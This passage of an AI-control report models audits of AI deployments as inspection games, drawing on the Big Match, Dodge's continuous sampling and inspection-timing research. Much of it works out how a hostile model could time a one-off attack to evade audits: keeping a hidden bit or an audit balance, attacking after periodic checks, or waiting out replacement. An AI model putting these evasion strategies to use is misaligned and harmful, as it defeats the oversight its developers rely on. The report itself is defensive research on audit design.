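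The results also don't carry over reliably from one model to the next. In Affonso's tests, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% to 1.5% over several generations, while the rate for Google's rose from 8% to 57%. Wording can matter as much. In a bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun also studied, GPT-4o-mini held a low value in some cases, and it bluffed in 8% of these under one description of the rules and in about two thirds under two others. Claude Haiku's rate hardly changed.

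## Attacking once in a game of unknown length

A developer may not know whether a model will stay in use for a month or five years, and may have no data to justify the probabilities that the calculations with a known ending hazard required. Game theorists handle this by looking for a single strategy that does well in every long game. Their standard example is the Big Match, in which one player can make a single irreversible move.

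### The Big Match as an inspection game

Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) describes it as a guessing game. Each day, player 2 chooses 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the choice, earning a point if he is right. The first time he predicts 1, he earns a point on that day and every later day if he is right, and never earns another if he is wrong.

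Now let player 1 be a model that can attack once, and player 2 a defender who decides each day whether to audit. Predicting 1 is an attack, and choosing 1 means leaving the day unaudited. A successful attack does one unit of harm on that day and on every later day, as it might if the model gained lasting control of a server. An attack on an audited day fails, and the defender shuts the model down. If she audits a day of honest work, the audit costs her as much as a day of harm. Her losses are:

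| | Defender audits | Defender does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model works honestly | 1 today | 0 today |
| Model attacks | 0 from today on | 1 from today on |

After each day, the model learns whether the defender audited it. This interpretation of the game is original to this text. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) has the closest published version, in which player 2 declares each round "safe" or "unsafe" and player 1 decides whether to stop the game.

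### When both sides know the length

Suppose there are k days left, including today, and that each day after today is worth 1/2 on average to the model. If it attacks today with probability x, its expected total is

(1 − x) × [1 + (k − 1)/2] if the defender audits, and

(1 − x) × (k − 1)/2 + xk if she does not.

The two are equal when x = 1/(k + 1), and each is then k/2. The defender can limit the model to the same total by auditing with probability 1/2. An honest day then gives the model 1/2 on average, and an attack gives it all k remaining days half the time. The argument holds on the last day, when k = 1, and so by induction on every earlier day. The average value of the game is therefore 1/2 per day at any length.

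In a game of 10,000 days, the probability that a model that hasn't yet attacked will do so that day rises from 1 in 10,001 on the first day to one half on the last. Overall, the attack has a 1 in 10,001 chance of coming on any given day, and the same chance of never coming.

The two sides need very different information. As Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2023) point out in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, player 2 can toss a coin every day without knowing the length of the game, its history or even what day it is. Player 1 must know how many days are left. If the model plans for 10,000 days and the defender knows both its plan and the true length, it does much worse when the plan is wrong:

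| True length | Defender's best reply | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | Never audit | 0.05 |
| 10,000 days | Any | 0.5 |
| 100,000 days | Audit each of the first 10,000 days | 0.05 |

The model has probably not attacked by the end of the short game, but in the long one it has almost certainly attacked while the defender was still auditing every day.

### One strategy for every long game

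A game has a uniform value v if each player can nearly secure v without knowing how long the game will last. More exactly, for every margin ε above zero there must be a length N and a single strategy for each player that works in every game of N days or more. Player 1's strategy must secure him an average payoff of at least v − ε per day, and player 2's must hold that average to at most v + ε. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value. In a stochastic game, the players' choices affect both today's payoff and the situation they face tomorrow.

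The uniform value of the Big Match is 1/2. The defender secures it by tossing her coin, but the model's side is much harder.

Suppose the model attacks at a constant rate of 1 in 10,001. If the defender audits every day until she catches it, she wastes 10,000 audits on average and loses nothing after that. Over ten million days, her average loss is 0.001 per day. If the attack rate is lower, the game just has to be longer before her average loss becomes negligible, and if the rate is zero, she doesn't need to audit.

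A timetable of changing attack rates fails too. Under any timetable, the chance that an attack is still to come eventually falls below 1%. The defender can audit every day until then and never again. She catches any attack before she stops, the cost of her audits becomes negligible in a long enough game, and the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. Hansen and colleagues (2023) call such strategies worthless because they cannot guarantee more than the lowest possible payoff.

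The model therefore has to respond to the defender's past actions, even though each day begins in the same situation until the model attacks. This seems to conflict with the usual advice to ignore sunk costs, but Hansen and colleagues warn that this advice would wrongly imply that every strategy in the Big Match is worthless.

### Counting the audits

Blackwell and Ferguson found a strategy that works in 1968. In the audit version, the model keeps a running balance, which is the number of audited days so far minus the number of unaudited ones. The higher the balance, the less likely it is to attack. *The Big Match in Small Space* gives a later version by Kohlberg, in which the attack probability is ξ² when the balance j is zero or below and

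ξ²(1 − ξ)^j

when it is positive. The number ξ is small and sets how close the guarantee comes to 1/2. With ξ = 0.1, the model attacks with probability 1% when the balance is zero, about 0.35% when it is 10, and about 1 in 19,400 when it is 50.

Each wasted audit gives the model a point, so the model gains many points by waiting if the defender audits most days. If she leaves most days unaudited, it gains few points by waiting, but an attack will probably succeed.

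The defender also knows the balance, but she gains little by trying to audit only when an attack is relatively likely. Each audit raises the balance by one and each unaudited day lowers it by one, so before she can audit at a balance of, say, 5 for a second time, she must leave a day unaudited at a balance of 6. The model is almost as likely to attack at 6 as at 5, and an attack on the unaudited day would succeed. Only her first audit at each balance of zero or more has no matching unaudited day. With ξ = 0.1, the attack probabilities on those first audits add up to 10%, however long the game lasts.

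A defender who audits forever has less than a 10% chance of ever catching the model, and otherwise loses a point every day. If she never audits, the model attacks after about 100 days on average and wins every day from then on.

The guarantee is of little use in short games. If the game lasts 10 days and the defender never audits, the same strategy earns the model about 0.05 per day. A smaller ξ brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2 but takes longer to work. With ξ = 0.01, the model waits about 10,000 days on average before attacking a defender who never audits.

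### A clock and one bit of memory

The balance can take more and more values as the game goes on, so the model needs a memory that can grow. Game theorists long wondered whether a fixed amount of memory could be enough. The answer depends on whether the model also has a clock, meaning that it knows the number of the day, and on whether its memory is private:

| What the model can use | What it can guarantee in long games |
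|---|---|
| A clock alone | Nothing |
| A fixed amount of memory alone | Nothing |
| A clock and a fixed amount of memory, updated without randomness | Nothing |
| A clock and a fixed amount of memory that the defender can see | Nothing |
| A clock and one private bit, updated at random | Almost 1/2 |
| A running balance with no upper limit | Almost 1/2 |

The result for a clock and one private bit is the main theorem of Hansen and colleagues (2023). Their strategy divides the game into blocks of days. At the start of each block, the model sets the bit to "ready". After each auditedday, the bit has a fixed chance of switching to "stand down" and staying there until the next block. The model attacks only if the bit is at "ready", with a probability that increases towards the end of the block.

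For example, in a block of 44 days with a margin of ε = 0.1, the chance of standing down after each audited day is 19%. If the bit is still at "ready", the model attacks with probability about 0.1% on the first day and 91% on the last. If the defender leaves the whole block unaudited, the model attacks with probability 99%, and any attack succeeds. If she audits every day, it attacks with probability about 1%. If she audits exactly half the days, in any order, a successful attack is nearly as likely as a caught one.

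The blocks lengthen slowly enough that no single block has much effect on the average, but fast enough that the model's total risk of attacking in heavily audited blocks stays small. The model needs the clock to determine which block it is in and how far through that block it is.

It also has to hide the bit. A defender who could see the bit would audit while it was at "ready" and stop as soon as it switched to "stand down". In a 44-day block she would need only about five audits, and any attack would fall on an audited day. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* proves that no other use of a visible memory of fixed size would help the model in the Big Match. A visible memory can work if it grows, and a number of memory states proportional to the logarithm of the number of days is enough for near-optimal play in every finite stochastic game.

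An AI model may see today's date but remember nothing of its earlier work. Knowing the date can be enough to beat upfront auditing, but it guarantees the model nothing when it attacks once in a game of unknown length.

### If the defender commits first

The table shows what the model can guarantee against a defender who responds to its plan. But in the basic audit game, the defender moves first. If she commits to tossing a coin every day, every attack plan, including a constant attack rate, gives the model exactly 1/2. She then loses the advantage that knowing the plan would have given her over a model with little memory.

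A defender who knows the game's length can recover a little of this advantage by auditing early. If her audit probability falls linearly from 5/6 on the first day to almost zero on the last, a position-blind model in a long game can earn at most about 0.455 per day at any constant attack rate.

If the length is unknown, the defender cannot guarantee doing better than 1/2 by a fixed margin in every long game. To do so, she would have to audit clearly less than half of the days, because otherwise the audits alone would make her loss too high if the model never attacked. But then a model that attacks at a very low constant rate will probably attack on an unaudited day. If it does, and the game lasts much longer than the model's usual wait, the model wins on almost all of the days. In this game, the defender therefore needs to know the length to gain anything from early auditing, even against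 a position-blind model. This argument and the figure of 0.455 are the text's own working.

### Uncertain time preferences

*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) extends the problem from unknown lengths to unknown time preferences. A player gives each day's payoff a weight, and the weights add up to one and never increase over time. An average over 10,000 days is one set of weights, and discounting at a constant rate is another. Every such set is a mixture of plain averages over different lengths, so uncertainty about how much the future counts amounts to uncertainty about how long the game will last.

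The discounted average that the model can guarantee depends on whether the ending hazard is known. With a known hazard of 0.0001, the model can guarantee 1/2 by attacking at a constant rate of 1 in 10,001. If the true hazard is ten times higher or lower, the same rate guarantees only about 0.09.

Neyman proves that players in finite zero-sum stochastic games can protect themselves against small errors of this kind. For any sufficiently narrow range of time preferences, each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal throughout. If both players use these strategies, their payoffs hardly change across the range.

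"Narrow" here refers to Neyman's measure of the distance between two sets of weights, which is the largest difference in the weight they give to any one day. Averages over one day and two days are 0.5 apart, whereas averages over 10,000 and 100,000 days are only 0.00009 apart. A tenfold error about the length of a long deployment can therefore count as small.

A player may have to respond to the history of the game to get this protection, even though a timetable would be enough if the time preference were known exactly. Neyman explains that when play so far has gone well for some of the possible preferences, the player can adjust later play to suit the others. In the audit game, a model that has already gained from many wasted audits has done well if the game ends soon, so it can wait in case the game is long. A decision-maker with no opponent never needs to use history in this way.

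### Limits of the comparison

The defender in the Big Match audits each day with probability 1/2 because a wasted audit is as bad for her as a day of harm. If a wasted audit is only c times as bad as a day of harm, she should audit with probability 1/(1 + c), and her average daily loss is c/(1 + c). At c = 0.01, she audits 99% of days and loses about 0.01 per day. She still doesn't need to know the game's length, but she needs an unlimited supply of audits. If she had only 100 audits and used them with probability 1/2 each day, they would run out after about 200 days, and a model that had waited could then attack safely.

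The model's good strategies also depend on learning about the audits, which a real developer might keep secret. Hansen and colleagues (2023) cite a theorem by Levy showing that the model can still play almost optimally if it learns about the audits late, even if the delay grows nearly as fast as the number of days played. It can guarantee nothing if the delays are slightly longer than that.

The analysis also assumes that both sides know the payoffs. Sorin, in *"Big Match" with Lack of Information on One Side (Part I)*, studies similar games in which one player lacks information about the game, and finds that a value may not exist. In that case, the highest payoff one player can guarantee himself is less than the lowest payoff the other can hold him to. A defender who does not know what a model would gain from an attack may be in such a game.

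The uniform value is a long-run average, so it ignores any fixed number of days at the start. A model that attacks successfully on day 5,000 has an average payoff close to 1 if the deployment is long enough. But if the developer retires the model on day 3,000, it does no harm.

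## Auditing a deployment that keeps growing

A deployment can also run much longer than the defender expected. A popular model may pass the planned number of tasks within weeks, and the defender then has to decide how many of the additional tasks to audit. The calculations for AI deployments in this section are this report's own.

### When the plan was too short

Suppose first that the model is position-blind and the defender uses the square-root rule for upfront audits. In the earlier example, where an audit costs a hundredth of the harm from one attack (c = 0.01), she audits the first 607 of 10,000 tasks and expects a total cost of 11.8. If the deployment runs to 40,000 tasks, the audits cost the same but the expected harm roughly quadruples, bringing the total to 29.9. The total would have been 23.9 with the right number of audits for 40,000 tasks, so planning for only 10,000 raises it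 by 25%.

At the planned length, the harm and the audits each cost about the same. A deployment k times as long multiplies only the harm by k, whereas the right plan would have multiplied both by √k. The mistake therefore multiplies the total cost by

(k + 1)/(2√k).

This is 1.25 for k = 4 or k = 1/4, and about 5 for k = 100. A defender who thinks the length could be anything from 2,500 to 40,000 tasks can therefore plan for 10,000 and lose at most about 25%.

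She can also correct part of the mistake later. If she learns at task 10,000 that 30,000 more are coming and audits the next 606 tasks, the total falls from 29.9 to about 26, even if the model foresaw this correction when it chose its attack rate.

None of this reassurance holds if the model is position-aware. Such a model waits until the 607 audits are finished before it attacks, so each task added to the deployment adds one more successful attack.

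### A schedule for any length

Against a position-aware model, auditing every task with the same probability a limits the expected number of successful attacks to (1 − a)/a, however long the deployment lasts. At 10%, the best rate for 10,000 tasks, the limit is 9. But the expected number of audits grows with the number of tasks, so the best rate, 1/√(cN), falls to 1% for a million tasks. Keeping the rate at 10% would then bring the combined loss from audits and attacks to 1,009, compared with 199 at 1%.

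She could instead lower the audit probability as the tasks accumulate. Suppose it never rises, and let a be its value at the last task, N. Each attack is then audited with probability at least a, so the model's expected number of successful attacks is at most (1 − a)/a.

Now let the probability at task t be 1/√(gct), where g is a number still to be chosen. By task N, the harm is at most about √(gcN), and the audits have cost about 2√(cN/g). Their sum is smallest when g = 2, whatever N is. The defender should therefore audit task t with probability

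1/√(2ct),

or with certainty when this exceeds 1. At c = 0.01, she audits all of the first 50 tasks, about 10% at task 5,000, 7% at task 10,000 and 0.7% at task 1,000,000.

The total cost is at most √2, or about 1.41, times the cost of the best constant rate for the true length. At c = 0.01, the worst-case totals are:

| Tasks | Best constant rate for that length | 10% throughout | Falling schedule |
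|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 19 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 62 | 109 | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 199 | 1,009 | 281 |

A defender who doesn't know how long the deployment will last loses up to 41% more than one who does. Changing the audit rate continuously may be awkward, so she could instead halve it each time the number of tasks quadruples. With the best starting rate, she then loses at most about 1.73 times as much as if she knew the length.

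To do this much harm, the model has to wait until just before the end. If it starts attacking at task 10,000, it succeeds about 13 times on average, compared with about 140 times if it starts at task 1,000,000. If it can't predict when the deployment will end, it may wait too long and never attack.

The audit team still has to grow, though more slowly than the service. If the number of tasks doubles every quarter, the number of audits rises by about 41% a quarter. If the service instead stays at 100 tasks a day, the team does about 10 audits a day after 50 days and 5 a day after 200 days.

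### Why the schedule fails for decisive harm

A model that needs only one success does best to attack on the task with the lowest audit probability, regardless of how many attacks it could make before an audit catches it. Under the falling schedule, it can succeed 93% of the time at task 10,000 and 99.3% of the time at task 1,000,000. Under any schedule that falls towards zero, a model that waits long enough is nearly certain to succeed.

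A falling schedule did help in a deployment with a known ending hazard, because the model risked losing its chance to attack while it waited. If the service keeps growing and nobody plans to retire the model, the defender can't count on that risk.

She therefore has to hold the audit rate constant, so the number of audits grows in proportion to the number of tasks. To keep the model's chance of success at one half, she must audit half of all tasks, which means 5,000 audits in the standard case and 500,000 in a deployment of a million tasks.

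With a position-aware model and a known deployment length, the cheapest policy is to audit every task if that costs less than the harm from an attack, and to audit none if it costs more. For example, if an attack would do $1 billion of damage and each audit costs $100, auditing every task is cheaper than accepting the harm when the deployment has fewer than 10 million tasks.

If the length is unknown, a defender who cares only about total cost could audit everything until her auditing costs equaled the harm from an attack, and then stop. Her total cost would never be more than twice that of the best policy for the true length. But once she stops, an attack is certain to succeed if the deployment continues, and few people would accept that if the attack would be catastrophic.

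### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories have dealt with production of no fixed length since the 1940s. In 1943, Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a plan for inspecting items as they come off a production line. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the plan. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are good, then checks only a fraction f of the items. As soon as he finds a defective one, he goes back to checking every item.

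In an AI deployment, the items would be tasks and the defects would be attacks. Unlike in the basic audit game, the deployment continues after an audit catches an attack. The plan would suit a defender who keeps using the model after an audit finds something wrong, perhaps because she can't tell whether it was an attack or a mistake.

Dodge assumed that production was in "statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability p that an item is defective, with the items independent of one another. A position-blind attacker behaves in exactly this way. If inspectors replace every defect they find with a good item, the share of defective items that get through is

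p(1 − f)(1 − p)^i / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i].

This share is small when p is small, because there are few defects, and also when p is large, because the inspector is nearly always checking everything. It peaks in between. With f = 1/100 and i = 100, the peak is at a p of about 3.5%, where 2.6% of all items are defects that get through.

### Defects that an adversary times

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, although a different one. In the worst case, an adversary knows whether the inspector is checking every item or only sampling. During full inspection, the adversary supplies only good items, because a defect would be caught and would prolong the full inspection. Once sampling begins, it makes every item defective until the inspector finds one.

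On average, this takes 1/f items, of which 1/f − 1 get through. The inspector then checks i good items in a row and returns to sampling. Each cycle therefore lasts an average of 1/f + i items, and the share of defects that get through is

(1/f − 1)/(1/f + i).

The limit that Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, attributes to Lieberman is (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is the same expression multiplied above and below by f. With sampling at 1 in 100, the limits are:

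| Clean items needed (i) | Limit with steady, independent defects | Limit with defects timed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6% | 49.5% |
| 900 | 0.29% | 9.9% |

An adversary that can time its attacks does 19 times as much damage in the first case and 34 times as much in the second. Requiring more clean items reduces both limits, but the longer plan depends even more on the assumption that defects are random.

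The inspector checks only 1% of items as long as he finds no defects. Against the adversary, however, with i = 900, he checks about 90% of items in the long run, and all the items he doesn't check are defective.

*Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class of Continuous Sampling Inspection Plans* (White, 1965) shows how to calculate such limits for a whole family of plans. It treats Nature as a player who may submit defects at any time, and uses linear programming to find her best strategy. According to Hryniewicz, White showed that the limit without control describes a process run by an omniscient "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector, and critics often call these conditions unrealistic. The critics are probably right about production lines, because a worn machine produces defects whether or not sampling has begun, but a position-aware model could wait until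 sampling begins.

The sampling method also becomes important. Hryniewicz lists three acceptable methods for Dodge's plan: check each item with probability f, check every hundredth item (if f is 1/100), or check one item chosen at random from each hundred. All three sample random defects fairly. But a position-aware model that faced an audit on every hundredth task could attack on the other 99 and never be caught. If the model can see the audits, random choice within each hundred has the same gap as the blocks of 1,000 tasks modelled on nuclear safeguards. Only the first method, which audits each task independently, prevents the model from using its position or past audits to predict the next one.

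### Limits on an average

In 1945, Wald and Wolfowitz published inspection plans designed to work even when production is not under statistical control. Girshick (1948) explains the simplest one in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*. The inspector divides a batch into equal segments and checks one random item from each. Once he has found a set number of defects, he checks every item in the remaining segments.

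For example, the inspector could divide 10,000 items into 100 segments of 100 and begin full inspection after the first defect. On average, at most 99 defects, or 0.99% of the items, would then get through. The number is the same for a model that faces independent 1% audits in the basic game. Wald and Wolfowitz claimed that even Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being from physics that sorts individual molecules, could not push the average above this limit.

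Girshick's proof assumes that the contents of each segment are fixed before the inspector draws his sample. In an AI deployment, the model would still be producing them at that point. If it could see the audits, it could attack only after each segment's audit, and it would average 4,950 successful attacks per batch without being caught.

Girshick points out that even the original demon, which could not raise the average, could outwit the statistician by ordering the defects so that some stretches of production were very bad and others very good. He found that the quality of a batch varies most from one inspection to the next if the demon puts the segments with the fewest defects first. A customer who received one of the bad stretches would get little benefit from the average. The average is also of little benefit against decisive harm, since one bad stretch is enough to cause it.

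In *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, Girshick (1954) warns that guarantees like these may hold only over a very long run if the inspector samples few items. He developed the plan to check punched cards at the US Bureau of the Census, where the average error rate almost never exceeded 2%. Inspectors checked 1 card in 20 for operators whose recent work was poor and 1 in 50 for those whose recent work was good. Checking good operators less often saves effort when errors are honest mistakes. But a model that attacked on every task would average 19 successful attacks before being caught at the 1-in-20 rate and 49 at the 1-in-50 rate, so it would benefit from having a good record.

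Several later versions of Dodge's plan have the same weakness. Hryniewicz describes a multi-level plan that lowers the sampling rate further each time a run of inspections finds nothing, and another that returns to full inspection only if a second defect appears soon after the first. These changes make inspection less work and less disruptive. But a model that knew the rules could work honestly until it reached the lowest sampling rate and then attack, or, under the second plan, be caught once without triggering full inspection.

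Girshick warns that, in his experience, inspectors who have to check everything usually become careless because the task is so large. A defender who plans to audit 900 tasks in a row may therefore not get 900 perfect audits.

### Short runs and early endings

These limits apply to endless production. Hryniewicz notes that real production runs are finite, and cites approximate results for them by Blackwell (1977) and others. In a short run, the opening period of full inspection can matter more than the long-run average. With f = 1/100 and i = 900, a model that attacks on every task once sampling begins succeeds on average 63 times in a deployment of 1,000 tasks, always within the last hundred. That is a rate of 6.3%, compared with the long-run limit of 9.9%. If the deployment ends before task 900, the defender audits everything and the model never succeeds.

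If the defender withdraws the model after the first catch, Dodge's plan becomes a mixture of upfront and uniform auditing. With i = 100, the defender audits the first 100 tasks and then 1% of the rest, for a total of about 199 audits in a deployment of 10,000 tasks. A position-blind model can average about 25 successful attacks and a position-aware one 99. If the defender did all 199 audits at the start, those averages would be 18 and 9,801.

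When the deployment grows to 100,000 tasks, the position-blind model lowers its attack rate, and its expected number of successes is about 71. That number approaches 99 in longer deployments, but it never exceeds 99 for either the position-blind or the position-aware model. The full audits at the start slowly become less useful, while the 1% audit rate still works without a prediction of the deployment's length.

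### Random or periodic inspections

A defender of a long deployment might prefer a fixed routine, such as a thorough review every month. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) ask when a routine is better than inspecting at random. In their model, a firm's quality changes by chance over time, but effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. A regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's true quality, and wants to keep the firm working hard at the lowest cost.

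If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm honest, she should inspect at a constant hazard rate, so that an inspection is equally likely today however long ago the last one was. If the firm knew the dates in advance, it could put in effort just before each inspection and relax afterwards. If she mainly wants to learn the firm's quality, she should inspect at regular intervals, because a random inspection might come straight after the previous one, when there is little new to discover.

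When both aims matter, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length with no inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the others in a pool for random inspection. Varas and colleagues think this helps explain why restaurants get surprise hygiene inspections, while American aviation rules require some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

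The firm still has a reason to work during the inspection holiday because quality is persistent, and damage from neglect may remain when inspections resume. In the audit game, an attack during one task leaves no trace in the next, so a model that knows its position in the deployment could attack throughout the holiday at no risk. This favours a constant hazard rate for audits aimed at attacks. A monthly review would still be useful for finding ordinary faults that develop slowly.

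The case for random timing is weaker if each inspection uncovers all past misconduct. Periodic and random inspections can then work equally well, unless misconduct changes how long the job lasts. If neglect might cause a breakdown that ends the job, a distant inspection deters little because the job may end first, and random inspections are cheaper. If the job ends with a breakthrough, someone who shirks expects the job to last longer, and periodic inspections are cheaper.

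An AI developer who kept complete records could audit old tasks and discover a model's past attacks. But an audit months later could only prevent further attacks, not undo the earlier ones.

### When nothing has gone wrong for a while

A defender may be tempted to stop auditing after a long period without a detected attack. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies this temptation. It begins with New York City's inspections of illegally divided homes. When analysts used city data to predict which buildings were dangerous, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to over 70%.

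Such data come only from places where inspectors look. In Che and colleagues' model, the risk switches between high, when people sometimes get opportunities to break the rules, and low, when they don't. The inspector can't see which it is. Detecting a violation proves that the risk is high, while monitoring for a period without detecting one makes it more likely that the risk is low. If she stops monitoring, she learns nothing, and the risk may rise without her noticing.

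An inspector who monitors only when the immediate benefit exceeds the cost does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data. Under the best policy, the inspector also considers how monitoring will inform later decisions. When the risk looks low enough, she reduces monitoring to just enough to keep her estimate of the risk steady until she detects something.

The auditor's wish to collect data also deters violations, because people know she will monitor more than the immediate risk justifies. She loses this advantage if they can see the same detection records and work out what she believes. An AI developer would therefore have good reason to keep audit results from the model.

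Che and colleagues assume that each opportunity goes to a different person, who does not consider how a violation will affect later monitoring. A single model that handles every task could plan further ahead. Their argument for continued monitoring probably still applies, because as a service grows, new customers or tools may create opportunities for attack that did not exist at the start.

The falling audit schedule never reaches zero, but it assumes that the opportunities stay the same. After a major change, the defender could restart it. If she did this ten times at equal intervals over a million tasks, she would carry out about three times as many audits as if she ran the schedule once.

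### What a clean record supports

Suppose a defender audits 1,000 tasks, chosen at random from a million, and finds no attacks. By discovery sampling, she can say with 95% confidence that the attack rate was below 0.3%, but a rate just under that would still mean nearly 3,000 attacks. If the service grows to 10 million tasks and she again audits 1,000 and finds none, there could be nearly 30,000 attacks at the same confidence level.

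She would have to audit about 95,000 of a million tasks to rule out more than 30 attacks with the same confidence, and 950,000 to rule out even one.

The limit stops growing if the number of audits grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If each task independently has a 1% chance of being audited, a model that makes 298 or more attacks has at most a 5% chance of avoiding every audit. This holds however the model times its attacks, and whether the deployment contains 10,000 tasks or 10 million. Under the falling schedule at c = 0.01, the equivalent figure after a million tasks is about 420 attacks.

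The defender can infer much less about future attacks than about past ones from a clean record. If failures are random, like occasional software faults, she can at least assume the failure rate will stay the same as long as the system and its work don't change. Even then, she can't predict far ahead. If she considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand, then after 1,000 clean audits there is only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and about a 0.1% chance that the next million tasks will contain no failures.

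The prediction becomes much stronger if she had some reason to expect that the system never fails. Suppose she gave that a 90% chance before the audits and otherwise considered every failure rate equally likely. After 1,000 clean audits, the chance rises to about 99.99%.

This reasoning fails if the other 10% is the chance that the model is hostile and waiting for a better opportunity. As with upfront auditing, clean audits then leave the 10% unchanged, and auditing at random doesn't help because there are no attacks to find yet. Random audits can limit what the model does once it starts attacking, but only if the defender is still running them.

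Quality engineers consider an intermediate case, in which a process runs well for a time and then suddenly gets worse. Hryniewicz describes a measure by Hillier (1964) that limits the extra defects that get through after such a change. Under Dodge's plan with sampling at 1 in 100, an average of 99 defects get through before the inspector finds one, regardless of how common defects have become. If 10% of items are now defective, the inspector takes about 1,000 items on average to find a defect, and has a 37% chance of finding none in the next 1,000.

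As a service grows, that delay gets shorter in days but stays the same in tasks. The defender would wait ten days on average for the first catch at 100 tasks a day, and only a few hours at 10,000 a day. In both cases, an average of 99 attacks would already have succeeded by then.

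## When the model is replaced by a new one

A growing service usually outlasts the model that runs it. When the developer retires the model, a successor takes over its work, and the defender has to decide how much she can infer about the new model from her audits of the old one. The old model may also behave differently if it expects to be replaced. The calculations for AI models below are this report's own.

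### How long models stay in service

Developers now publish their models' retirement dates. The table uses Anthropic's *Model deprecations* for Claude models and *OpenAI API models*, a community-run list on endoflife.date, for OpenAI's. The starting date for a Claude model is the date in its technical name, which can differ from its public release date by a few weeks.

| Model | In service from | Retired or due to retire | Months in service |
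|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 |

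Service lives have become much shorter since GPT-4. The table exaggerates the change a little, because recent models that are lasting longer have no end date yet. Anthropic expects to keep each of its newest models in service for at least a year or so after release.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In practice, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months. A reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, also gives two weeks as the minimum for preview models.

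A company can withdraw a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its release, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but developers can use it through the API (the interface for other companies' software) until April 2027. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gave 14 October 2026 as GPT-5.5's last day in those three products, and endoflife.date still listed the model as active in the API in late November. Its deployment continued, since the same weights were still receiving tasks, but the mix of tasks must have changed. Audits of its ChatGPT conversations would therefore reveal little about its work for developers.

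Users don't always choose when their model is replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that people who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown* that OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT's menu in June without notice and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.5. His post is not fully reliable, because it also said that GPT-5.3-Codex would stop accepting API requests on 30 June, but OpenAI's schedule keeps it running until April 2027.

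Service can also stop temporarily. Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026, but Anthropic again lists it as active, with no retirement before June 2027. A pause in training, by contrast, can keep the current model in service longer by delaying its successor. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training its latest models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The next Astra model on endoflife.date's list is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November.

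### Waiting for a better opportunity

A hostile model that expects to be replaced has to weigh the opportunity in front of it against better ones that may come too late. Axelrod and Iliev analysed a similar choice in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). Their attacker has a secret way into a rival's computer system. Using it now may reveal it, but if the attacker waits for a more important occasion, the rival may have fixed the flaw by then. The model has four main quantities:

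- The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by attacking now. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the probabilities of future ones.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the method will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker does not use it now.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will attack.

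Let w be the value today of one unit of gain in the next period, and G(T) the average gain from an attack when the stakes are at least T. The value V of having the method is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

Attacking now is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the attacker should attack when s is at least w(P − S)V.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die, w = 0.9, and an attack that halves the chance that the method survives. If persistence is 0.1, the attacker should attack on any roll. At 0.8 it should wait for a 3 or more, and at 1 for a 4 or more. Stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an attacker who can probably use the method again has less reason to save it.

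The spread of the stakes also matters. If the stakes never change, as for a criminal selling stolen card numbers, the attacker has no higher stakes to wait for. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should be more patient.

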